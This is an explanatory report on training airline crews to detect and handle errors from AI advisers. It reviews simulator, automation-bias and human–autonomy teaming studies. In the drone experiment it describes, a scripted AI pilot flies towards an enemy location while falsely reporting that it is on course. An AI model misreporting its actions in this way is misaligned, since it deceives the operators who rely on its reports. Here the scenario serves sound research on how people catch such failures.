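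Some pilots already use a routine of this kind in normal operations. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit*, a 2024 study, examines pilots' opinions of a "reset method" introduced in 2017. Halldale's *First Look* reports that several pilots found it too long and that they used two of its steps, physical distance and muscle relaxation, significantly less than the others. These opinions don't measure performance, but like the simulator trials, they suggest that a routine should be short.

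None of these trials compared a routine with varied practice, so they can't show which is better. The routines are probably less useful for AI failures that are hard to notice than for obvious emergencies. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, startle was associated with slower responses, but surprise was not. A wrong recommendation is unlikely to startle anyone, so the calming step is less useful there. The observing step could help a crew who are already uneasy about the adviser, by prompting them to check the fuel gauge and the age of the data. But pilots start a routine only after something strikes them as wrong, so it can't help them catch a confident wrong output.

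### The objection that beginners need predictable practice

Instructors may worry that unpredictable practice slows beginners' learning. A trainee who doesn't yet know what an engine failure feels like may spend the session confused and remember little of it.

The Delft trial gives some support to this worry. The varied group took longer to identify rudder failures throughout the practice. They were also slower with engine failures during the low passes, but only in the first of the two comparisons. The participants were airline pilots who already understood the basics of flying with a failed engine, and they got an explanation after the first run of each pair, so they were never confused for long. A complete beginner might have needed much more help. The researchers left open how much unpredictability to use and when to introduce it.

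Even a captain with 10,000 flight hours is a beginner at working with an AI adviser, so airlines should probably start everyone with predictable practice. In the first session, the instructor could tell the crew about the old runway report in advance, show them where its age appears and let them practise the check. The next runs would vary the airport, the weather and the size of the error. Later sessions would mix in other failures and correct advice, and the instructor would stop telling crews which to expect. Landman and colleagues recommend a similar progression for startle routines, with scenarios that gradually become more stressful and difficult.

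Starting gently also has a risk if pilots always control the pace. *Negative transfer of training*, a report published by the FAA, describes a stall recovery experiment with two groups of 20 airline pilots. One group flew into the stalls themselves and let them develop before recovering. The other started from a paused simulator and had to recover as soon as it was released. In a surprise stall afterwards, the first group felt more time pressure and lowered the nose less aggressively, although they tended to be better at recognising stalls. Letting crews trigger an AI failure could likewise help them learn its signs, but they would also need practice with failures that happen at a bad moment.

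Instructors should also be careful about judging progress by how quickly crews find the fault during training. In the Delft trial, the varied group was slower to find it than the group that later lost control of four aircraft.

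## Guided exploration of failures

The crew that left for B at minute 6 of the diversion session made a good decision without finding out why the adviser had recommended A. In guided exploration, trainees have to diagnose the failure themselves. The instructor gives planned hints as they work and explains the fault afterwards.

Unpredictable practice also hides the failure from trainees, but they don't have to investigate it. In the Delft trial with uneven thrust, a pilot could do well just by keeping control and landing. In free trial and error, trainees have to investigate, but they get no hints and may stop before they find the answer.

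In a guided version of the diversion session, the crew would have to work out which of the adviser's inputs was out of date and which other outputs depended on it. If they got stuck, the instructor might ask where the adviser's data on the condition of A's runway comes from.

### Why exploring might help

*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) argues that people build a good mental model mainly by acting on it, because their errors show them where it is wrong. Suppose a pilot assumes that the AI adviser always has the latest runway reports. When the controller's report on a runway differs from the adviser's, the pilot knows which assumption to correct. A pilot who is told beforehand that the adviser's report is out of date never tests that assumption. Trainees who explore failures themselves also practise planning a search, checking their progress and changing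 their approach, and those skills could help with failures they have never practised.

The psychologist Albert Bandura took the opposite view, that learners should be "spared the costs and pain of faulty effort". A beginner who sees an autopilot fail to follow a selected climb may not know whether to suspect a sensor, the computer, the motor that moves the elevator or their own button presses. They may press buttons until something works and never discover the principle the exercise was meant to teach.

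### Two meta-analyses

Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants. In this method, trainees get basic information, difficult tasks and very little help, and the trainer encourages them to make errors and learn from them. In nearly all the studies, participants learned to use software.

*Costs and Benefits of More Learner Freedom* (Carolan, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) compared more exploratory training with less exploratory training. A US Army report, *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), gives the effect sizes from that comparison.

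The table shows the difference between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour error management training in the first column and more exploration in the second.

| | Error management training | More exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.44 | −0.15 |
| Tasks similar to the practised ones | +0.20 | −0.13 |
| Tasks unlike the practised ones | +0.80 | +0.16 |

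If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.80 means the average trainee in the better group outscores about 79% of the other group, compared with 58% for a difference of 0.20.

The overall results differ partly because the comparisons differ. Error management training had an effect size of 0.58 when compared with step-by-step instruction, but only 0.19 when compared with exploration without error encouragement. Both meta-analyses found that exploration prepares people better for unfamiliar tasks than for familiar ones, which is a good reason to consider it for AI failures.

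Plott and colleagues also found that more exploration helped experienced trainees (+0.34) but badly hurt novices (−1.06). It helped slightly with learning procedures (+0.11) but hurt problem solving (−0.28). Even captains are novices with a new AI adviser, and diagnosing its errors is problem solving, so leaving crews to explore alone would probably be a mistake. These averages are less certain than they look because the analysts treated several results from the same study as independent.

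Feedback may matter too. Error management training clearly helped on tasks where trainees could see the effects of their actions (an effect of 0.56), but had no reliable benefit where the feedback was unclear (0.19). The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Trainees using a word processor can see straight away whether a table is in the right place, whereas a wrong recommendation from an AI adviser can look fine until the aircraft reaches the airport. Hints can supply some of the missing feedback. *Meta-Analysis of Inquiry-Based Learning*, which combined 72 studies across different age groups, also found that guidance helped, with an effect of 0.66 on learning activities.

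As with varied practice, trainees may look worse during training. In an experiment from the dissertation *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, trainees who learned to avoid errors did better during training, but those who learned from errors did better on new tasks afterwards.

### A trial with autopilot failures

*Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant aviation experiment, in which 45 Dutch general aviation pilots, in three groups of 15, trained to use the autopilot of a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. The pilots could fly on instruments but had no type rating, so they had little experience with complex automation.

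Everyone had 15 minutes of teaching and a ten-minute familiarisation flight, then two hours of simulator training. The pilots first learned each set of autopilot functions in normal flight, then faced failures that affected those functions. The failures included a blank main flight display, a blocked airspeed sensor and a fault that stopped the autopilot from moving the elevator. Each time, the pilots had to complete a simple flying task using all the automation that still worked.

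Pilots flew each failure twice. Before the first run, one group heard what would fail and how to respond. The other two groups had to find out for themselves, using a four-step routine that they had learned at the start:

1. Notice that the autopilot is behaving abnormally.
2. Identify the faulty sensor or system.
3. Work out how the fault affects the autopilot.
4. Switch to another source of information, or to a simpler level of automation.

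One of these two groups also got two hints. The first came 30 to 60 seconds after the failure and narrowed the possible causes. The second came near the end of the run, or just after it, and narrowed the solutions. In one scenario, the instructor first asked whether the pilot could find out the current heading, and later whether they had looked at the other screen. The pilots then had a moment to reach a diagnosis before hearing the answer. All three groups knew the solution by the second run, so everyone practised it.

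The pilots flew six test flights later the same day. Two of the flights repeated failures from the training in a different place or phase of flight, and the other four introduced new failures, such as a lost GPS signal. After each flight, the pilots said what they thought had failed.

| | Guided exploration | Unguided exploration | Told beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, average | 74.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
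| Flights solved in time, median | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Knowledge test, median | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The guided group diagnosed significantly more failures than either other group. Based on the paper's test statistics, the probability that a randomly chosen guided pilot would outscore a randomly chosen unguided pilot is about 80%, counting ties as half. The unguided group had the same routine and the same hidden failures but did no better than the pilots who knew the failures beforehand. The guided group's advantage therefore probably came from the hints and the guided attempt at a diagnosis that followed them.

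The groups did not differ significantly on the knowledge test or in how many flights they solved. Guided exploration therefore improved diagnosis but did not clearly improve what the pilots did next. The marking was fairly generous, because pilots could earn credit by naming either the failed part or the function they had lost.

The researchers expected exploration to help most with new failures, as in Keith and Frese's meta-analysis, but its advantage was no larger for those than for practised ones. The new failures may have been too similar to the practised ones to test this. A pilot who had learned what happens when the autopilot can't move the elevator could use much the same reasoning when it couldn't move the ailerons. Going from an old runway report to a misheard clearance would be a bigger step.

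### Problems with the evidence

The paper reports its results inconsistently. Its results section states that the unguided group found the right autopilot modes significantly faster than the group told beforehand, while the guided group narrowly missed significance. It then gives the unguided group two different average times, 124.5 and 121.2 seconds. The discussion describes the guided group as both significantly and nearly significantly faster. The abstract agrees with the first version. The mix-up hardly affects the averages, since both are about 30 seconds below the 152.1 seconds of the group told beforehand. A bigger weakness is that these times leave out flights in which the pilot never found the solution.

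The discussion also describes mental effort during training as significantly higher in the two exploring groups, but the results section gives p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Exploring may well have taken more mental effort, but this trial doesn't establish that.

The diagnosis scores appear to be based on seven answers per pilot, although the paper describes only six test flights. The group medians were 85.7%, 57.1% and 42.9%, which are six, four and three sevenths. Fifteen pilots with seven answers each would give 105 answers per group, and 78, 54 and 51 correct answers produce the three reported averages. No whole number of correct answers out of 90, the total for six flights, produces any of them. The researchers may have scored one flight twice or left a seventh out of the description. Even if every guided pilot and no unguided pilot got credit for the extra answer, removing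 it would still leave the guided group ahead by 70% to 60%, but a gap of ten points would be much less convincing than the reported gap of 23.

An earlier experiment at the same university fits the finding about unguided exploration. In *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, Van Leeuwen (2020) compared ten private pilots who explored without guidance to ten who knew the failures beforehand. Those who explored without guidance did somewhat better on new failures and somewhat worse on repeated ones, but neither difference was significant.

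The advantage of guided exploration over direct instruction is less certain. *Investigating the Impact of Training on Performance* (Carolan, McDermott and colleagues, 2011) found, in interim results from the Army project, that direct instruction significantly outperformed guided exploration on tasks unlike the practised ones. The 2024 trial favoured guided exploration, and the type of instruction may explain the difference. Pilots who know what will fail can practise the response without practising diagnosis, while a good direct course could teach diagnosis step by step. The trial didn't include such a course, and the pilots who were told about the failures beforehand weren't given the four-step routine.

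The test also came straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Two hours wasn't enough for most pilots to become proficient, and some struggled to choose the right autopilot mode before anything had failed. Airline pilots would start with more knowledge of automation, so they might have less need for hints, at least with a conventional autopilot.

### Diagnosis when no part has failed

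The four-step routine assumes that abnormal behaviour has a faulty part behind it. An old runway report comes close to this, because the crew can find the bad input and work out what depends on it. But a learned system can give wrong advice when all its sensors work and all its data are current. The routine would need to change along these lines:

| Step | Conventional autopilot | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
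| 1. Notice | Spot abnormal behaviour | Compare the advice with what the crew expected |
| 2. Diagnose | Find the faulty sensor or system | Check the inputs, then check the advice against other evidence |
| 3. Trace the effects | Find which functions the fault affects | Find which other outputs share the doubtful input or prediction |
| 4. Respond | Use another source or a simpler mode | Get the answer another way, and decide what would justify using the adviser again |

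The first step changes because wrong advice can look normal. Each pilot could name a preferred airport before looking at the adviser's ranking, so that any disagreement stands out. This takes time, and the pilots may be the ones who are wrong, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

In the second step, the crew need to be allowed to stop looking for a cause. Even engineers often can't explain a neural network's error, and a crew in a holding pattern have less time and less information. If the inputs are correct but other evidence contradicts the advice, the crew have enough of a diagnosis to act.

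The third step requires information from the developer. In the Delft simulator, a blocked airspeed sensor affected only one vertical autopilot mode, while a failed air data computer left only the simplest mode working. Pilots could learn from a diagram which modes depended on which components. Crews would need a similar diagram for an AI adviser, showing which outputs come from ordinary calculations and which from learned predictions. If one network produces several outputs, an error in one is a reason to check the others.

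In an invented case, the adviser recommends A because it predicts a thunderstorm will pass to the north. The weather radar shows that the storm has turned. It is now 10 nautical miles from A and moving towards it at 40 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes, at the same time as the aircraft. The adviser has the same radar data, but its learned forecast gives too little weight to the turn. The crew may not find this fault on the adviser's details page, but they can see that the forecast and the radar disagree, ask the controller whether aircraft are still landing at A, and choose B while continuing to use the adviser's fuel figures.

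The instructor should time the first hint from the moment the turn becomes visible on the radar, because until then the crew have nothing to find. The first hint could be "Where does the adviser's forecast put the storm when you land?" and the second "Which of its figures would still be right if the storm hit A?" Afterwards, the instructor may not be able to explain why the forecast underestimates the turn, but can show when it does by replaying recorded outputs with the storm on different tracks. If the model is frozen, crews could try this themselves on a ground computer, changing one input at a time. Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's afternoon errors in much the same way, by switching off the shadows.

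Crews should get fewer hints as they improve. Plott and colleagues found that temporary support worked better when trainers withdrew it according to each trainee's progress (0.72) than when they withdrew it on a fixed schedule (0.29), although the analysis included only eight studies.

Training for human–AI teams should not adopt the Delft instruction to keep using as much automation as possible. The researchers needed it to measure understanding, and they acknowledge that it may not be the wisest approach in a real flight. With an AI adviser, it would reward crews for relying on a system they had good reason to doubt.

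### Teaching with chosen examples of errors

Pilots who explore a reliable AI system on their own will rarely see it fail. If the adviser is wrong in 1% of cases, a pilot who tries 30 random cases has only a 26% chance of seeing even one error:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

It would take 299 cases to raise that chance to 95%, and seeing one error would give little idea of when to expect the next. An instructor who already knows where the adviser goes wrong can choose examples that show the pattern.

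The evidence for teaching with chosen examples comes from outside aviation, and the studies here used human errors or solved problems, not AI errors. Keith and Frese describe a 2006 experiment by Joung, Hesketh and Neal in which firefighters studied stories based on real incidents. One group read stories in which the person in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, while the other read success stories. The group that studied mistakes later identified more of the problems in new scenarios. This is encouraging for training people to work with AI because the firefighters learned from errors they hadn't made themselves.

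Worked examples, which show how to solve a problem step by step, also help. Carolan and colleagues' 2011 analysis of 27 studies found a benefit of 0.48 on similar problems and 0.33 on new types of problem, but none on more complex ones (−0.07). The examples helped much more when trainees saw them during initial instruction (0.83) than during practice (0.10). This suggests going through an AI adviser's typical errors in the classroom before the crew start exploring in the simulator.

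Beginners may need more guidance than the Delft hints gave. In *Learning by exploring*, Newman and DeCaro had 123 undergraduates explore statistical variance before a lesson on it. Those who explored with complete worked examples scored higher on a later test than those who filled in partial solutions or invented their own. A mathematics exercise is very different from flying, but the result is a reason to compare full examples with hints when training pilots who are new to an AI system.

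Like the simulator sessions, the storm examples need matched cases in which the adviser is right. If its forecasts are poor when a storm turns suddenly but good when a storm keeps a steady course, the instructor could show a storm turning towards A, then one approaching A steadily from the same distance. Before seeing what each storm did, pilots would say whether they trusted the forecast. Afterwards, they would write down when they would check the adviser.

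The instructor could then test the pilots' rules on storms they hadn't seen, counting missed failures and wrong overrides separately. A pilot who writes "check whenever a storm is within 20 miles" might catch every error but spend time checking many good forecasts. The airline would also have to rerun the whole set of storms through the adviser after each software update.

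## Teaching crews the limits of an AI teammate

An airline can teach a crew about an AI system's limits by describing them, by letting the crew experience some of the system's errors, or by having the crew practise communicating with it. For the diversion adviser, a page could explain that a data-link fault can leave it with an old runway report, and a simulator session could reproduce that situation. The crew could also practise what to ask the adviser, what to tell it and how to correct it. In the experiment closest to this kind of training, practising communication made teams better at handling an AI pilot's errors, but learning that it made errors did not.

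### Warnings compared with experience

In work published in 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, three researchers in Berlin, compared warning people about an automated aid's mistakes with also letting them experience some. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system, a task much like monitoring equipment from a control room. When something failed, the aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. The researchers told everyone that the aid could make mistakes. During training, one group saw only correct diagnoses, while the other also saw some wrong ones.

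The group that had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, although some of its members still checked too little. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about 21% of the 24 participants in the 2008 study accepted a wrong diagnosis during the test. These participants had generally checked less than the others.

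The study is good evidence that seeing errors in training makes people check more, but it was too small to show whether this experience also reduces the number of people who follow wrong advice. Only five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the wrong advice. If the two groups were equal in size and four of those five came from the group that had only heard the warning, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 32% of the time.

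### Experience with one kind of error

A second experiment from the same laboratory used missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. On the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second, the researchers taught them to use the diagnostic aid and told all of them that it could fail. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training.

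The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
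| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experience made a large and statistically significant difference at the first missed alarm. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. By the second missed alarm, the group that had only heard the warning had caught up, probably because they had learned from the first to watch for more. An airline can't leave crews to learn this way, because their first missed alarm might come on a flight with passengers.

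Seeing the aid fail to raise alarms didn't help participants catch its wrong diagnosis. By then it had failed to raise two alarms during the test, and half the participants had also seen it fail to raise two in training, yet 17 of 23 people followed its advice. They had learned to look for faults the aid didn't report, but not to question its diagnoses. In the earlier work, by contrast, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did no extra checking when the aid reported no fault.

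The diversion adviser similarly has separate functions. It ranks airports when the crew ask, and it should update the ranking when conditions change. A crew that has seen it fail to update the ranking after visibility fell might start routinely checking the time of the last update. On this evidence, they would probably still accept a confident recommendation of an airport with a closed runway. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function.

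The paper also describes the ability to doubt one function without doubting the others as an advantage. But it doesn't report how often participants rejected correct diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether the training made people too suspicious. It also doesn't report whether the extra checking slowed their other tasks, which included recording a reading every minute.

### Checking without noticing

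Checking doesn't always reveal an error. About a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. Manzey and colleagues found more such cases in an experiment with 56 engineering students, most of whom worked with one of three versions of the aid. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it, and 11 of them had checked all the necessary readings.

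The time students spent on each reading suggests why. Those who caught the error slowed down sharply when a reading contradicted the diagnosis, while those who checked everything and still followed the advice took no longer than usual. The second group seem to have checked the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

In a second experiment, 88 students accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and then immediately reported what they had noticed. Some had checked too little, some had looked but missed the contradiction, and some had noticed it but discounted it. More experience of errors might help the people who checked too little. The others need to learn what a contradictory reading looks like and how much weight to give it.

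Before checking the data behind the diversion adviser's recommendation, a crew could decide what finding would change their minds. In the worked session, one pilot could say "A's runway is too short if the code is 2" and then ask the controller for the code. The crew would then have a specific question to answer instead of looking over the data generally. No experiment described here has tested this habit, but it would add only a few seconds.

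The 88-student experiment also compared the effects of errors and correct advice. Half the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start, then worked with a reliable aid for one or four half-hour blocks before it failed at the end. Manzey and colleagues concluded that failures affected people more strongly than a run of good advice did. A single failure in training may therefore influence a crew for longer than expected, though the longest run of good advice was only about two hours.

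Pilots make errors similar to those of students supervising a life-support system. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice improved their decisions, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing.

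Training may not remove this tendency completely. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking, and that experts have it too. In the Berlin experiments, however, experience cut failures to notice the first missed alarm from 80% to 18%, so the results don't support the review's claim if it means that training is useless. The remaining 18% is consistent with a weaker claim, that some people will make these errors whatever their training.

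### A document, a practice round or neither

The Berlin experiments gave everyone the same short warning. A fuller description could tell people how the system makes decisions and what it does well. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared such a description with a practice round. Sixty university students and staff, 20 in each group, played a surveillance game in which they flew one aircraft and an AI agent flew another. The two aircraft identified targets on a map, and some targets had weapons that could damage the aircraft.

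One group read a six-page document about the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. A second played a practice round with the agent. The third learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
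| Average on a three-question quiz about the agent | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The largest difference in average score was 20 points, the value of identifying two targets. This was small compared with the variation within each group. The differences in quiz scores were not statistically significant either, but the quiz had only three questions, so it could easily miss a real difference in understanding.

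The training changed how people played. The AI aircraft could withstand more damage than the human's, so it was the better choice for inspecting the weapons. Both trained groups sent it to do this more often than the untrained group, especially in the first two rounds, and those who had read the document adopted the tactic fastest. The untrained group began to discover it in later rounds.

The document also made people cautious. Many of its readers left the AI aircraft to inspect all the weapons and kept their own aircraft out of danger. That usually earned about 1,300 points, but the AI aircraft couldn't inspect every weapon alone before time ran out. These players therefore missed the bonus for finishing early, which could be worth more than 1,000 points, though many players who tried for it lost more from damage than they gained. In an airliner, a strategy with fewer very bad results might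 well be preferable even if it also had fewer very good ones.

Participants' comments suggest what a description of an AI teammate should include. Twenty-three valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and route, because this helped them predict its actions. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, because this helped them divide the work. Most found the two formulas behind its choices too complicated to use during the game. Eight of the 20 people who read the document needed a round or two before they could apply it.

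The practice round gave people confidence to use the agent's automatic mode. Eight people in the practice group called the mode effective, compared with two in the other groups combined. Some people who hadn't practiced avoided it because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment once points were at stake. But the practice group also reported significantly more effort and frustration.

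General experience with AI was no substitute for this training. Among people who had read the document or practised with the agent, those with a background in AI or machine learning scored 1.45 on the quiz, compared with 2.11 for the rest. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the lower-scoring group applied expectations from other systems. People without that background also had misconceptions, such as assuming that all machine-learning systems keep learning while in use. Pilot training should correct both the misapplied expectations and the misconceptions.

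This experiment provides little evidence about handling failures, because the researchers did not make the agent fail. The agent also followed hand-written rules, and participants needed video game experience. The experiment's main value here is showing that people can read and use a description without getting better results overall. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, but did not test the combination.

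### A drone team with an AI pilot

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of whether training prepares teams for AI failures. Thirty teams of two participants, a navigator and a photographer, flew a simulated drone and photographed ground targets. The participants believed that the drone's pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but the pilot was actually a hidden person following a script.

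The team communicated by text. The navigator sent the pilot each target and any limits on speed or altitude. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera settings. Once the photographer had a good picture, they told the others and the team moved on. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so the participants couldn't take over if the pilot made a mistake.

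Each team got 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. The researchers varied both to create three kinds of training, with ten teams in each.

| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained the controls, the roles and the basic sequence of messages | The AI pilot waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting information |
| Coordination | Also explained what information each teammate had and encouraged the team to share it | The AI pilot waited only 20 seconds |
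| Trust calibration | Also warned that the AI pilot was "still in development", made mistakes and needed persistence | The AI pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the team to send the message again |

Teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the other four had two. Johnson and colleagues distinguished autonomy failures, in which the AI pilot misunderstood something or made a bad decision, from automation failures, in which the drone or its equipment broke down. Their analysis excluded one failure that combined both kinds.

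There were three autonomy failures:

| What the AI pilot did | What the team had to do |
|---|---|
| Failed to understand messages and kept asking for the same information | Keep sending accurate information until it understood |
| Used the wrong speed and altitude for the target | Send the correct settings until it applied them |
| Flew towards an enemy location after a simulated cyberattack, while reporting that it was on course | Alert an outside intelligence contact and return to the route |

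In each case, the team also had to take a good photograph within seven to ten minutes. In the automation failures, the photographer's or pilot's display lost flight data, the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, or every participant's screen lost power.

Johnson and colleagues chose the training by studying the three best and three worst teams in an earlier experiment. The best teams had overcome equipment failures by sharing information quickly, and AI failures by persisting with the AI pilot. They therefore expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with AI failures.

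### What the training changed

Neither prediction came true. Coordination training helped teams overcome more autonomy failures than control training did, but made no difference to automation failures. Calibration training did not significantly help with either type of failure.

| Measure | Coordination compared with control | Calibration compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
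| Automation failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Information sent for each request | More (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

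The third measure is the number of times team members offered information divided by the number of times they asked for it. A high score suggests that they anticipate what their teammates need. Coordination training raised the score even though the AI pilot went back to its slower timing after practice.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to entrainment, in which one member's timing gradually influences everyone else's. In their account, the AI pilot asked for information early, so its teammates began offering it early. That is plausible, but the slides had also encouraged these teams to share information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI pilot's example from that of the slides.

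The result for autonomy failures is important but not very secure. Each group had only ten teams and three such failures, and the researchers had predicted that the benefit would come from calibration training. The effect of training across all three groups had a p-value of 0.036, but a strict correction for testing two types of failure would require a value below 0.025. The comparisons were with the control group, so they show that coordination training did better than control training but not that it did better than calibration training.

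The efficiency result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The test treated more than 900 attempts at targets as independent, but the researchers had trained only 30 teams. Attempts by the same team resemble each other because a slow photographer is slow across targets.

Calibration training kept people's trust in the AI pilot steadier. After the last mission, they agreed with "I trusted the pilot" about as much as they had after the first, and significantly more than either of the other groups did. A longer questionnaire about the AI pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no such effect.

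Trust that stayed steady may not have been accurate. By the end, the AI pilot had misunderstood messages, used the wrong settings and flown towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course, so a team that trusted it less may have been right. The teams with coordination training reported less trust than those with calibration training, yet they were the ones that overcame more autonomy failures than the control group. An airline that judged its training by trust ratings alone could pick the wrong programme.

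### Why knowing about the faults was not enough

One possible explanation is that calibration training showed teams very little of how the AI pilot could fail. They were told that it made mistakes, and in practice they encountered a slow reply that they could fix by resending the message. They did not see it use the wrong altitude or report a false position. In the Berlin experiments, experiencing one kind of error did little to prepare people for another, so a slow reply may have prepared teams poorly for a cyberattack.

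The teams may also have lacked the skill to act on what they knew. The students in the Berlin experiments spent a session managing faults by hand before they used the aid, so they knew what to do once they noticed that it had missed an alarm. Johnson's participants had 70 minutes of training in all, most of it about a new task. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibration training may have helped teams identify a failure without preparing them to resolve it through communication.

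Well-judged trust could also make little difference in this task, because teams that doubted the AI pilot could keep messaging it or give up, but could not fly the drone themselves. An airline crew that doubts the diversion adviser can ask the controller and choose an airport without it. Johnson and colleagues expect trust calibration to be more useful when people have a choice like this.

The experiment is evidence against relying on a warning and a brief demonstration. It is much weaker evidence against extensive practice with realistic AI failures, because none of the teams had such practice. It also suggests that a session revealing an AI system's faults has to give the crew practice in dealing with them. A lecture on how the adviser once recommended a flooded runway would be closer to Johnson's calibration training than to the worked diversion session.

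Johnson's participants were aged 18 to 33 and came from a university and the surrounding area, not from airlines. Pilots already learn to share information and challenge each other, so they might gain less from coordination training. They might gain more from calibration training if they already have the communication skills that these participants seem to have lacked.

### Practising communication with the diversion adviser

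In this invented exercise, the adviser lets the crew enter newer information by hand. It ranks Airport A first because it is using an old runway report. The controller tells the crew that A's runway condition code is now 2, and they enter it. The adviser recalculates the landing distance and ranks Airport B first. Having corrected the input rather than just rejecting the ranking, the crew can keep using the adviser for the rest of the diversion.

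In early runs, the training version of the adviser could follow the example of Johnson's AI pilot and ask within 20 seconds whether the crew have a more recent report. In later runs, it would behave like the real system and not ask, so the instructor could see whether the crew still offer the information. Without those later runs, crews might assume that the adviser needs nothing more when it doesn't ask.

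The instructor should also include a run in which the correction fails and the adviser keeps A at the top even after the crew enter code 2. Persistence helped in Johnson's experiment because the teams had no other way to steer the drone, but in a holding pattern it uses up fuel. A sensible rule might be to enter the code once more, confirm the landing distance by hand and then leave for B whatever the adviser shows.

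The crew can also enter a wrong correction. One pilot might mishear the code, or enter B's code for A, and the adviser would then give bad advice because of the crew's mistake. The crew should therefore treat each entry as carefully as a change to the flight management system, with one pilot entering the code and the other checking it against what the controller said. The debriefing could compare how often the crew volunteered information with how often they had to ask each other for it, as Johnson and colleagues did.

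### Perturbation training

Coordination training did not help Johnson's teams with equipment failures. Teams often had to route information differently after a failure. For example, when the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot, the navigator had to pass them on. The training had drilled the usual sequence of messages, so it gave teams no practice in replacing that sequence.

Perturbation training deliberately disrupts the way a team normally coordinates. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, which found that the training prepared all-human teams for new conditions similar to these equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues left it out of their own experiment because they wanted to test training that worked mainly through the AI pilot's behaviour, but they suggest combining it with coordination and calibration training in future research.

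In perturbation training, the trainer changes who can get information and how it reaches the person who needs it. The AI system may work perfectly throughout. The varied practice in the Delft trial instead changed the failure and its details.

For the diversion session, suppose one pilot normally flies while the other operates the adviser and the radio. An instructor could disrupt that arrangement in several ways:

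| Disruption | What the crew have to change |
|---|---|
| The adviser's display fails on one side of the cockpit | The other pilot reads out the ranking and the age of the data, or the pilots exchange tasks |
| Another aircraft blocks the radio frequency | The crew get A's runway condition from their dispatcher |
| The cabin manager needs one pilot's full attention for three minutes | The other pilot flies, watches the fuel and postpones the request to the adviser |
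| The adviser accepts requests but not corrections | The crew write down the correct runway code and do that part of the calculation themselves |

Each disruption leaves at least one way to get the necessary information, and the instructor records whether it reaches the right person before the fuel deadline. It makes sense to begin these runs only after a crew have a routine for working with the adviser, because otherwise there is nothing to disrupt. The disruptions should also vary, or crews will learn another fixed routine.

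The evidence for perturbation training comes from all-human teams. An AI teammate may adapt less well than a human one when the normal sequence changes. A human colleague who stops receiving messages might ask someone else, whereas an AI adviser might keep using its last data. Crews would then have to do more of the adapting, which could make the training more valuable for human–AI teams, or harder.

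### Testing the training with pilots and a real AI system

None of these training experiments combined qualified pilots with a machine-learning system. The Berlin studies used conventional automation, Bowers and colleagues used hand-written rules, and Johnson and colleagues used a hidden person. A direct test would use a frozen AI model with recorded errors, so that every crew faced the same errors.

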